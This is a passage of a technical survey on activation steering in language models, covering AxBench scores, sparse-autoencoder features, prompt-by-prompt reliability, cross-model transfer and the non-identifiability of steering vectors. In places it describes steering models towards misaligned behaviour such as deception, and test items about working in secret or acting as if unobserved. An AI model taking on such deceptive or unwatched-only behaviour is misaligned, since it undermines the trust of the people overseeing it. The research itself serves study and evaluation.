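Here t counts the tokens written so far, and ω and k control how fast the strength falls. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 for the first token, 119 for the second, 50 for the third and about 3 for the ninth. The vector therefore starts the reasoning, and the model finishes it with almost no steering. Slower fading, with k = 1 or 2, gave worse results. Xie also rescaled each steered state to its original length, a precaution used in many later methods.

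### Three ratings and a harmonic mean

A single measure of success rewards the wrong thing. If researchers count only how often the concept appears, the best possible output is the concept's name repeated for ever. If they measure only fluency, the best choice is not to steer. AxBench, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in January 2025, therefore uses three ratings, each of which a judge model sets to 0, 1 or 2:

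- **Concept:** how well the answer incorporates the concept.
- **Instruction:** how well the answer relates to what the user asked.
- **Fluency:** how fluent the answer is.

The overall score is their harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. Ratings of 2, 0 and 2 give zero, although their ordinary average is 1.33. Since the ratings are whole numbers, an answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2.

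*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) includes several rated answers from Gemma-2-9B. Steered with a feature for alcohol, the model correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then added a warning about excessive drinking. This answer scored 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, giving an overall score of 1.5. Steered with a feature for China, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer scored 2 for concept but 0 for instruction and 0 overall.

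AxBench computes an overall score for each answer before averaging across answers. Suppose one answer ignores the concept (0, 2, 2) and another ignores the question (2, 0, 2). Both answers are useless and score zero overall, so their average score is correctly zero, even though their average ratings are 1, 1 and 2. Because an answer with no trace of the concept and an answer that is pure gibberish both score zero, anyone tuning the steering strength also needs the separate ratings to know whether to raise or lower it.

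The judge model makes mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen list cases where it scored a concept 0 even though the concept was plainly there, including a feature for Spain that made the model write its code comments in Spanish. A small group of Danish students who also rated answers for them were more generous on some ratings, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another. In a larger check by Xenos and colleagues, 23 people rated 296 answers and ranked the methods in the same order as the judge. The ranking of methods is therefore more trustworthy than the score of any single answer.

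### What AxBench found

Wu and colleagues tested the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that contained it, and the model to be steered wrote 72 ordinary ones. Most other methods learned from these examples, whereas the SAE method used the feature each description belonged to.

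The steered model then answered ten everyday requests per concept at each of 14 strengths. The researchers used five of the requests to choose the best strength for that concept and the other five to score the model at that strength. The prompting baseline placed a prompt about the concept, written by a language model, before each request. The table gives the mean overall scores, out of 2.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
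|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits hidden states) | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
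| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| SSV (trained vector) | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning. The only steering vector that came close to them was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It is trained both to detect the concept and to make the desired answers more probable. SSV, which is trained only for the second goal, came last, so training a vector on the model's output does not guarantee success.

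SAE features scored lower on average than a plain difference of means, but difference of means beat them on only 59 per cent of concepts, counting ties as half. Choosing features by how well they detect the concept greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score. This is consistent with Arad and colleagues' distinction between features that detect a concept and features that drive the model's output. Clamping a feature scored 0.088 on average, compared with 0.165 for adding its vector.

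The SAE scores are so low that steering with the features may have had almost no effect. The published comparison does not include an unsteered model, but Xenos and colleagues later measured 0.17 for an unsteered Gemma-2-9B on AxBench concepts. They used a different judge, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

AxBench is also a harsh test. Neuronpedia's list includes concepts such as "terms related to programming errors and error handling", which few people would want in an answer about something else. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the concepts as often too fine-grained, and notes that the requests are sampled at random rather than chosen to bring out particular concepts. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor showing to the descriptions. A feature with a wrong description can score zero even when it has its usual effect.

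### The rebuttal of May 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen tested that last possibility by replacing the descriptions with tags from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with subjects such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of tokens in each post on which the feature was active, then found the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped tags with too few posts and features with an output score below 0.001. The output score is Arad and colleagues' quick test of whether a feature drives the model's output. They kept the 50 best matches between features and tags from each forum.

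They then clamped each feature to 20 different strengths in Gemma-2-9B, scored the answers as in AxBench, and chose the strength for each feature separately. On several forums, the SAE features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, a large improvement on 0.14 to 0.19, even though clamping had done worse in the original tests. Prompting still scored higher.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it seems, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the AxBench paper and did not retrain LoRA on the new subjects, which are easier. Prompting scored higher on these subjects than on the Neuronpedia descriptions, so LoRA probably would have too. LoRA was also the weakest of the fine-tuning methods on the 9-billion-parameter model.

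Changes to the strengths, the filter or the labels could explain the SAEs' improvement. Choosing a strength for each feature probably explains little of it. Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen believed that AxBench had used one strength for all features. The rebuttal used more answers to choose each strength, but when Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their old Neuronpedia descriptions, the scores were close to those in AxBench. No experiment varied only the rule for choosing strengths, so it may still have had some effect.

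The output-score filter made only a modest difference, so most of the gain must come from matching features to tags. Matching both supplies new labels and selects features that respond to clear, popular subjects. Jørgensen and Hansen partly separated these effects by restoring the selected features' old descriptions. With those descriptions, the features still steered better than random ones, even without the output-score filter, so part of the gain comes from selecting better features. The new labels presumably account for much of the rest. On the concept rating alone, the features scored nearly as well as prompting, so most of the remaining gap must come from relevance and fluency.

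The rebuttal therefore shows that some SAE features steer well and can be found using labelled data, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for whatever concept an operator needs, which is closer to what AxBench tested. The same procedure failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different set of SAEs.

### Autoencoder features against activation differences

Xie compared single SAE features with a difference of means on tasks where a program can check the answer without a judge model. The formatting tasks used the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, and the mathematics tasks used the base models, which were not trained to follow instructions. The last column gives the result of a plain instruction or of one added word. All figures are percentages.

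| Task | Unsteered | Difference of means | SAE feature | Instruction or added word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in JSON, a data format | – | 97.6 | 43.9 | 67.1 ("JSON") |
| Answer in lower case | 0 | 95.6 | 92.2 | 80.0 (instruction) |
| Answer in capitals | 0 | 65.5 | 81.6 | 70.1 (instruction) |
| GSM8K word problems, 2B | 5.8 | 12.1 | 16.8 | 16.4 ("Since") |
| GSM8K word problems, 9B | 22.3 | 53.4 | 49.1 | 53.9 ("First") |
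| SVAMP word problems, 9B | 64.7 | 54.5 | 68.6 | 67.5 ("to") |

Neither method is better overall. Xie concludes that SAE features are better for mathematics, but the difference of means did better on GSM8K with the larger model. Xie found no suitable SAE feature for making the model include a particular word, because the most active features were nearly the same with and without the instruction to include it.

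The mathematics results look less impressive when compared with the last column. Each vector made the model begin its answer with a certain word, and supplying that word worked about as well. The vectors seem to have triggered an ability to reason that one word could also trigger. Including eight worked examples in the prompt worked far better than either method, with the larger model scoring 69.6 per cent on GSM8K.

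Xie's best feature for capitals had the Neuronpedia description "rules and conditions in user agreements". A benchmark that used this description as the target would have scored the feature as a failure.

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) also reports only a small advantage for sparse features. The task was to steer answers to one of six levels of a scale used in teaching, from remembering facts to creating something new. On AxBench's harmonic mean, the sparse method beat the other methods at five of the six levels. At one of those five it scored 0.950 against 0.907 for a dense counterpart, and at another 1.399 against 1.389.

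### Has steering caught up with prompting?

On AxBench's own score, it has. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, began by measuring what a successful prompt does to the hidden states of the answer. They ran the model on the same answer with and without the prompt and subtracted. The prompt changed some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token. Their method lets the strength depend on the state:

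new h = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

The vector z is the steering direction, and w and b form a small probe that sets the strength for each token. In the best version, training fits all three at every layer so that the steered hidden states match those the prompt produces. An operator can then drop the prompt. These AxBench scores are for steering at layer 20, or at every layer where stated, and include results that Heyman and Vandeputte collected from other papers.

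| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| RePS (vector trained on preferences) | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer (a second network writes the vector) | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Imitating the prompt, one layer, constant strength | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Imitating the prompt, all layers, constant strength | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Imitating the prompt, all layers, strength set per token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

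Setting the steering strength separately for each token, the idea behind the method, adds less than 0.1 on either model. Most of the improvement over a difference-of-means vector comes from training the vectors to imitate a prompt and from steering at every layer.

AxBench's three ratings cover only a small part of what steering can damage, so a higher score is not enough to judge a method. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompts and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. Besides expression of the concept, it measured effects on knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities, and averaged eleven of these into one damage score. No steering method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without also doing more damage. The average weights all eleven effects equally, which is open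 to dispute.

The AxBench ratings show a trade-off between expressing the concept and following the instruction. On Gemma-2-2B, Yang and colleagues found that a prompt raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered the instruction rating by 0.11. The prompt-imitating method changed these ratings by +1.31 and −0.48, and difference of means changed them by +0.31 and −0.27. In general, trained methods had better trade-offs than vectors computed from averages.

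The results of these comparisons also depend on how good the prompt is. Yang and colleagues also tried a fixed template filled in with the concept's name. It raised the concept rating less (0.77) and lowered the instruction rating more (0.30) than a prompt written for the concept.

### When steering is still worth using

Prompts unsurprisingly do well, since developers train chat models to follow them. Steering is more useful when a prompt gives too little control or the model does not follow it well.

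The advantage of steering over prompting is clearest for behaviours that come in degrees. In the *Typhoon* installation, the target intensity rises and falls with the plot of the novella. Wei and colleagues compared steering with a prompt that named the required wind force for each passage and described it in detail. The rank correlation between target and measured intensity, where 1 means a perfect match in order, was 0.36 for the prompt, 0.80 for ordinary steering and 0.96 for an adaptive version of steering. The adaptive version generates eight candidates at different settings and keeps the one closest to the target.

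This test measured success with the same probe that was used to choose the steering settings, which favours steering. However, the artist's blind ratings gave a similar result, with 0.88 for the adaptive version and 0.29 for the prompt. The adaptive version also had eight attempts at each passage while the prompt had one, and a larger model might follow a graded instruction better than this small one did. The added control was accompanied by more faults, which the judge found in 58 per cent of passages with adaptive steering and 65 per cent with ordinary steering, compared with 44 per cent with the prompt.

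Steering can also help when a model can follow an instruction but doesn't do so reliably. In Xie's test, a plain request for lower case worked 80 per cent of the time and a steering vector 96 per cent. Heyman and Vandeputte combined prompting with a single-layer version of their steering method on formatting instructions. On Gemma-2-9B, the share of instructions followed rose from 85.7 per cent with the prompt alone to 93.1 per cent with both, and coherence hardly changed. On Mistral-7B, the share rose from 61.8 to 85.5 per cent, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

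A short instruction works badly for some behaviours. Xenos and colleagues tested a difference-of-means vector from which they had removed directions that vary just as much in texts about other concepts. Prompting beat it on AxBench, by 1.03 to 0.84 on Gemma-2-9B. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the same model scored 79.5 out of 100 without steering, 71.9 with a prompt and 92.2 with the vector. Steering also did better than prompting at expressing emotions and personality traits. The researchers tuned the steering for each concept but used a single short instruction as the prompt, so a more careful prompt might have narrowed the gap. In 20-turn conversations, their method ended up no better than a system prompt, and the other steering methods drifted.

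Researchers can also use steering to test feature labels, whether or not it outperforms prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for this than in a finished product. They argue that a feature that makes the model write about baseball is more likely to deserve the label "baseball" than one that is only active on posts about baseball.

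## Reliability across prompts, behaviours and models

Most of the scores so far are averages over many prompts, and a steering vector can have a good average but still fail often. A vector is reliable if it makes the same intended change on each prompt, including kinds of prompt not used to build it. A steering method is reliable if it also works on other models.

Suppose a vector is meant to make a certain answer more likely, and its effects on five prompts, per unit of steering strength, are 2, 1.5, 1, −0.5 and −1. The average effect is positive, at 0.6, but the vector makes the answer less likely on two of the five prompts. A vector with an effect of 0.6 on every prompt would have the same average but be far more reliable.

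### Measuring steerability

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to analyse these effects prompt by prompt. Their test questions offer two answers, one that shows the behaviour (y⁺) and one that does not (y⁻). A typical question asks whether the model would say that it achieves more by working in secret, and the choices are "Yes" and "No", labelled A and B. The model's preference is the difference between the scores, or logits, that it gives the two answers:

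m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

This equals the log-odds, the logarithm of p(y⁺)/p(y⁻). Tan and colleagues measured m at seven steering strengths and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the steerability, which is the change in log-odds per unit of steering strength. For an invented prompt, the measurements might be:

| Strength α | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
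| Log-odds m | −3.9 | −3.1 | −1.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

With these strengths, the slope of the best-fitting line is the sum of α × m divided by the sum of α², which gives 14 / 7 = 2. Steering with a strength of 1 raises m from −0.9 to 0.9. If the model must choose between the two answers, the probability of y⁺ rises from 29 to 71 per cent.

A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of its intended effect on that prompt. The model may still give the intended answer. For example, a prompt that starts at m = 4 and has a slope of −1 only falls to 3 at a strength of 1. The share of prompts with negative slopes therefore measures how often steering has the opposite effect, not how often the model answers wrongly. The straight line is also a simplification, and for many prompts the typical distance between the measurements and the line was larger than the slope.

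The slope for a set of questions is the average of its prompts' slopes, so it doesn't show whether steering worked backwards on some prompts, just as the 0.6 above didn't.

### Backwards steering

The 2024 study by Tan and colleagues covered 40 sets of questions, most of them written by a language model to test traits, opinions and attitudes to risk. It used 40 per cent of each set to compute a difference of means at the answer token, 10 per cent to choose a layer, and the rest for testing. The two main models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

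For every behaviour, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts, and for several behaviours this happened on almost half of the prompts. The most steerable behaviour was willingness to accept a new goal that is no better or worse than the old one. Narcissism and willingness to use force for good ends were among the least steerable. The choice of layer does not explain the failures, since a new search on the least steerable behaviours found the same best layer as before for almost all of them.

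The answer format explains some of them. Tan and colleagues balanced the training data so that y⁺ was A as often as B and "Yes" as often as "No", but the vectors still pushed the model more easily towards some answers than others. Steering towards "Yes" was usually easier than steering towards "No". The easier letter depended on the behaviour, and was B for accepting a new goal and A for awareness of being a text-only model.

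For example, suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the target behaviour by 0.6 and those of "Yes" over "No" by 1.4. The slope is then 2 when the target answer is "Yes" and −0.8 when it is "No". Over a set with equal numbers of each, the average slope is 0.6, but half of the prompts move away from the target behaviour. Some of the real question sets did have two separate clusters of slopes.

This differs from the familiar bias towards answering A, which changes m by the same amount at every steering strength and does not affect the slope. The usual corrections for that bias would therefore not help. Format is only part of the explanation, because in many sets most of the variation in slopes had no known cause.

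### New prompts

Tan and colleagues also applied the vectors to prompts with an added instruction. In one version, the user's message began with a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans." In a harder version, they built the vector under a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied it to prompts in which the user's message discouraged that behaviour, or the reverse.

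Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompts were mostly easy to steer under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Average steerability fell, however, particularly on Qwen. Rank correlation does not measure such a fall because it compares only the order of the behaviours.

Vectors transferred less well between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved differently under them. The relationship was weak (−0.26 on Llama and −0.46 on Qwen), but it is inconvenient because people mostly use steering to get behaviour the model would not otherwise show.

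### Different training prompts, similar failures

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether the vectors were poor because the training prompts did not bring out the behaviour strongly enough. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, 36 of the same behaviours and seven types of training prompt. The seven types were the possible combinations of one or more of three elements, namely an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. For each behaviour and prompt type, they built a vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 questions.

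All seven types had a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. Depending on the type, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29 to 43 per cent of test prompts. This share varied much more between behaviours, from 3 to 50 per cent. Even for the six most steerable behaviours, it was between 9.5 and 22.5 per cent.

The vectors for a single behaviour often pointed in different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular vectors, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain this, since 150 examples were enough to determine a vector's direction almost completely for most behaviours. The comparison may favour the type with only a filled-in answer, because all the tests used its question format.

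### Two geometric predictors

If the behaviour matters more than the training prompt, it would help to know in advance which behaviours will steer well. Braun and colleagues found two predictors in the hidden states used to build the vector. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), examines them in more detail.

Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector v and the differences dᵢ from the individual training pairs:

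cos(dᵢ, v) = (dᵢ·v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

In the earlier cheerfulness example, the differences (2, 3) and (2, −3) averaged to (2, 0), and each has a cosine of 2/√13 = 0.55 with that average. If the differences had been (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average would still have been (2, 0), but each cosine would have been 0.89. Agreement should matter because steering adds the same v to every prompt. If the change from one answer to the other has a different direction for each prompt, v supplies only a small part of the change required for any one of them.

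In the thesis, the individual differences were on average about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The steering vector is shorter because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. The differences for each behaviour had fairly similar lengths, so these ratios imply that their average cosine with the steering vector was roughly 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least. Even a good steering vector therefore matches the direction of most individual differences only loosely.

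Separation measures how far apart the two classes of hidden states lie along the steering direction, relative to their spread:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

Suppose the states that go with y⁺ have a mean of 1 along the direction and those that go with y⁻ have a mean of −1. If both variances are 0.25, then d′ = 2/0.5 = 4 and the classes hardly overlap. If both are 4, then d′ = 2/2 = 1 and they overlap heavily. Adding v moves the average y⁻ state to the y⁺ mean. When d′ is 4, this puts nearly every y⁻ state among the y⁺ states. When d′ is 1, a state's position along the direction is a poor predictor of its answer, so moving it is less likely to change the answer.

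Across the 36 behaviours, both measures correlated significantly with steerability and with the share of prompts that moved backwards. They are useful for ranking behaviours on this one model before steering, but they don't identify which prompts will move backwards. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) applies the same approach to sparse autoencoders, using geometric measures to predict how much strength each feature needs.

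Braun calls the relationship between agreement and reliability a correlation, and one result in the thesis is evidence against it being causal. Adding an instruction to the training prompts produced differences that agreed much more closely, but the resulting vectors were no more reliable. This is probably because every positive prompt contained the same instruction, which adds a shared component to every difference whether or not that component has much to do with the behaviour. High agreement is therefore a sign of a reliable vector only when the prompts do not create it artificially.

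The thesis also reports that linear classifiers separated the two classes with little or no overlap, even for behaviours for which steering worked badly. This is weak evidence that a good direction exists and difference of means misses it, because each classifier had only 1,000 training states with 4,096 numbers each, and a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of so few points in so many dimensions.

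### Fifty behaviours in free text

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no link between separation and steering success. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 rate how strongly each free-form answer showed the behaviour. The correlation between separation and the average rating was −0.045.

This does not refute Braun's result, because the two studies measured both separation and the effect of steering differently. Bas and Novak measured the gap between positive and negative examples without dividing it by the spread. In the example above, that gap is 2 in both cases, although d′ is 4 in one and 1 in the other. They also compared separation with the level of the behaviour under steering, whereas Braun used the change that steering caused. If the model already shows a behaviour without steering, its level can be high even when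 steering changes it little.

The study is more informative about which kinds of behaviour respond to steering. The table gives average ratings out of 100 for steering and for a short prompt telling the same model whom or what to imitate.

| Category | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of person, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
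| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but cannot supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. This is plausible for public figures, but their own evidence conflicts with it for the other categories. When they varied the steering strength, types of person reached some of the highest ratings, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower and declined sooner. They also applied all the vectors at layer 15, which may suit some categories better than others.

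Steering made the answers much less relevant and coherent. Average relevance was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. This drop in quality may explain some of the success on misaligned behaviour. Hallucination had one of the largest gains over prompting, more than 60 points, and a judge could easily mistake rambling, irrelevant text for hallucination.

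More training examples helped. With a vegan persona, vectors built from larger sets tolerated higher strengths before the text broke down.

### From one model to another

Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the behaviour and its questions rather than on the model. The rank correlation of steerability between Llama and Qwen was 0.77. When Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B were added, every pair of models had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.93. The spread of slopes within a behaviour was less consistent, correlating at 0.47 between Llama and Qwen.

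*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found large differences between them. Of the three methods it tested, only function vectors adds a vector to the hidden state. That vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that contain worked examples of a task. Task vectors replace the hidden state with one taken from such a prompt. DoLa compares the word probabilities implied by late and early layers, without changing the hidden states. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on only ten models, most of which gained little or nothing.

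The two vector methods were meant to make a model perform a task without examples in its prompt. The 11 tasks included giving opposites, naming capitals and translating words. The table shows the share of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
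|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, tuned | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for each combination and, for the tuned version, also the best strength and number of attention heads. Tuning made a great difference, and no single setting would have worked for every model. For instance, the vector for naming capitals had no useful effect on Mistral-7B until it included 128 heads, whereas the original work on another model needed about ten. Translating out of English failed on many models. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture, such as the number of layers or vocabulary size, but found no pattern.

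The two studies conflict less than they first seem to. A high rank correlation means that the same behaviours tend to be easier to steer in different models, but a method can still work well on one model and barely on another. The targets also differ, since getting a model to choose "Yes" when asked about a trait is easier than getting it to produce the right French word. An operator can use one model's order of difficulty as a rough guide to the next, but has to choose the settings again and test the result.

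### What a model says and what it does

Tan and colleagues used forced-choice questions because they make success easy to define. They recognised that free text is what ultimately matters, but relied on earlier findings that results from the two formats generally agree. There is some reason to doubt that agreement. According to Bas and Novak, Itamar Pres and colleagues found in 2024 that Contrastive Activation Addition, the averaging method used in most of these studies, was less effective under stricter evaluation than earlier work had reported.

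Many forced-choice questions also ask the model to describe itself. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether steering such descriptions changes decisions too. They steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters while the models answered questionnaires or played one of two gambling games. In one game the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other how far to pump up a balloon, with a growing risk of losing everything.

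The researchers added and subtracted each vector and measured the difference between the two results. They divided this difference by the standard deviation for random vectors and counted an effect as real only if the result was beyond 3.5. The table gives the median effects.

| Vector built from | Decisions in the games | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
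| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own decisions in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |

Vectors built from descriptions of people, including one that followed the persona recipe described earlier, changed what the models said about themselves in 31 of 40 tests but changed their decisions in none of 40. Vectors built from decisions did the opposite, and a vector from one game kept only 7 per cent of its effect in the other.

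Instructions seemed to affect both, but largely because of their wording. For example, an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible also suggests choosing large numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for such cues from the vectors, only 32 per cent of the effect on decisions remained.

The directions that changed decisions and those that changed self-descriptions were nearly perpendicular. Combining one of each pushed a model's self-descriptions and decisions the same way in 91 per cent of cases. When the self-description direction was reversed, the two moved in opposite ways in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model, so a steered model can describe itself as cautious while it gambles more.

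The experiment does not compare forced choice with free text, because the researchers measured both the questionnaires and the games from the probabilities of short answers. It also covers only one trait and single decisions. But it narrows what a steerability score can show. A steep slope on questions like "Would you say this?" is evidence about how the model describes itself, so its decisions have to be tested separately. Judging free text does not solve this problem if the judge only rates how much the model sounds like a risk-taker.

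### Would better vectors be reliable?

Supporters of steering can object that much of this evidence comes from one simple method, a difference of means at the answer token, applied at one layer. In the work described earlier, better choices of token and label raised success sharply, in one case to an average of about 95 per cent over 512 concepts. Da Silva and colleagues' results partly support the objection, since tuning raised the share of near-complete recoveries from 20 to 52 per cent.

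However, the higher scores do not measure reliability in the sense used here. The 95 per cent figure, for instance, allows a different strength for each question. Changing the source of the vector has not removed backwards steering. Braun and colleagues took several of their vectors from the last token of a prompt with an instruction, much like the source that Ye and colleagues later found best. These vectors moved about as many prompts backwards as the other types did. The test kept the layer and strength fixed, so a search over both might have helped.

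Braun draws a different conclusion from the same failures. If seven ways of eliciting a behaviour give equally unreliable vectors, the problem may be with adding any constant vector. The harder behaviours may need an intervention that depends on the hidden state, though the thesis does not test one.

Adjusting the strength to each input is a simpler step in that direction, but increasing the strength does not reliably fix steering failures. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering still failed on about a quarter of prompts at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the log-odds, but it often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

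The alternative is to try to identify failed steering attempts early. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses hidden states to predict, before the model finishes its answer, whether steering will succeed. With a good enough predictor, an operator could steer only when steering is likely to work and use a prompt otherwise.

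## What a working vector shows about the concept

When steering succeeds, it is natural to conclude that the vector stands for the concept inside the model. For cheerfulness, the argument would be:

1. Adding v to the hidden state makes the model write cheerful text.
2. Only a direction that represents cheerfulness would do that.
3. Therefore v represents cheerfulness.

The conclusion is that, without steering, hidden states have a larger component along v when the text is cheerful, and later layers use this component to continue in the same mood. A successful steering experiment establishes the first claim but doesn't test the second, which I will call the uniqueness premise.

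A difference of means has some independent support, because the hidden states used to build it extend further along v, on average, when the text is cheerful. But the same is true of many other directions, and a larger average along v doesn't show that later layers use v.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the rest of the model uses only the first. Adding (1, 0), (1, 5) or (1, −5) then has exactly the same effect on the output, even though (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92 and so point in almost opposite directions. Researchers can't tell from the output which of the three vectors represents the concept. In statistical terms, the direction is non-identifiable.

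Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, apply this argument to real models. For a small intervention, the change in the output logits is approximately

αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that describes how strongly each logit responds to each number in the hidden state. If the later layers ignore a direction n, then Jn = 0 and J(v + n) = Jv. A single ignored direction is enough to give infinitely many equivalent vectors, since any multiple of n will do.

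The proof holds only for small interventions, and J changes from prompt to prompt, so n would need to have no effect on later layers for any prompt. Such a direction may not exist, because a vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath offer indirect evidence that many such directions exist: hidden states from 200 prompts varied noticeably in only about 60 of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. This measures where hidden states vary, not which directions have no effect on later layers, and 200 states cannot vary in more than 199 dimensions.

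Their experiments covered five traits, including formality and sentiment, on Llama and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They steered with a difference-of-means vector, then with the same vector plus a random perpendicular direction, and used automatic classifiers to score the text. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen; differences below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible. Replacing the difference of means with a first principal component changed the scores by at most 0.25 standard deviations, although the cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

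These figures compare steered texts only with each other, so two vectors that both do very little would also agree. The two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 might really be like (1, 5) and (1, −5), or neither might have changed the sentiment much. On another set of prompts, adding the perpendicular direction changed the truthfulness and agreeableness scores by about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise increases the standard deviation, which would normally make a change measured in standard deviations smaller.

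Adding a perpendicular direction as long as v changed Qwen's raw logits by 85 to 105 per cent as much as adding v did, and Llama's by 54 to 84 per cent, so the later layers were clearly not ignoring these directions. Replacing v with a perpendicular vector of equal length moves the hidden state √2 times as far as adding one. This could explain why replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the logits more than adding a perpendicular one did, a result the paper emphasises. If a model responded equally to all directions, the ratio of the effect of adding to the effect of replacing would be 1/√2, or 0.71, and the ratios on Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73.

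The experiments do support non-identifiability relative to a coarse measurement, such as a trait score, which is a single number. For one prompt and a small intervention v, the score changes by g·v, where g is the score's sensitivity to each number in the hidden state. Moving in any direction perpendicular to g leaves the score unchanged, and in Llama these directions span 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions. Measuring more prompts and more kinds of behaviour rules out more of the alternative vectors.

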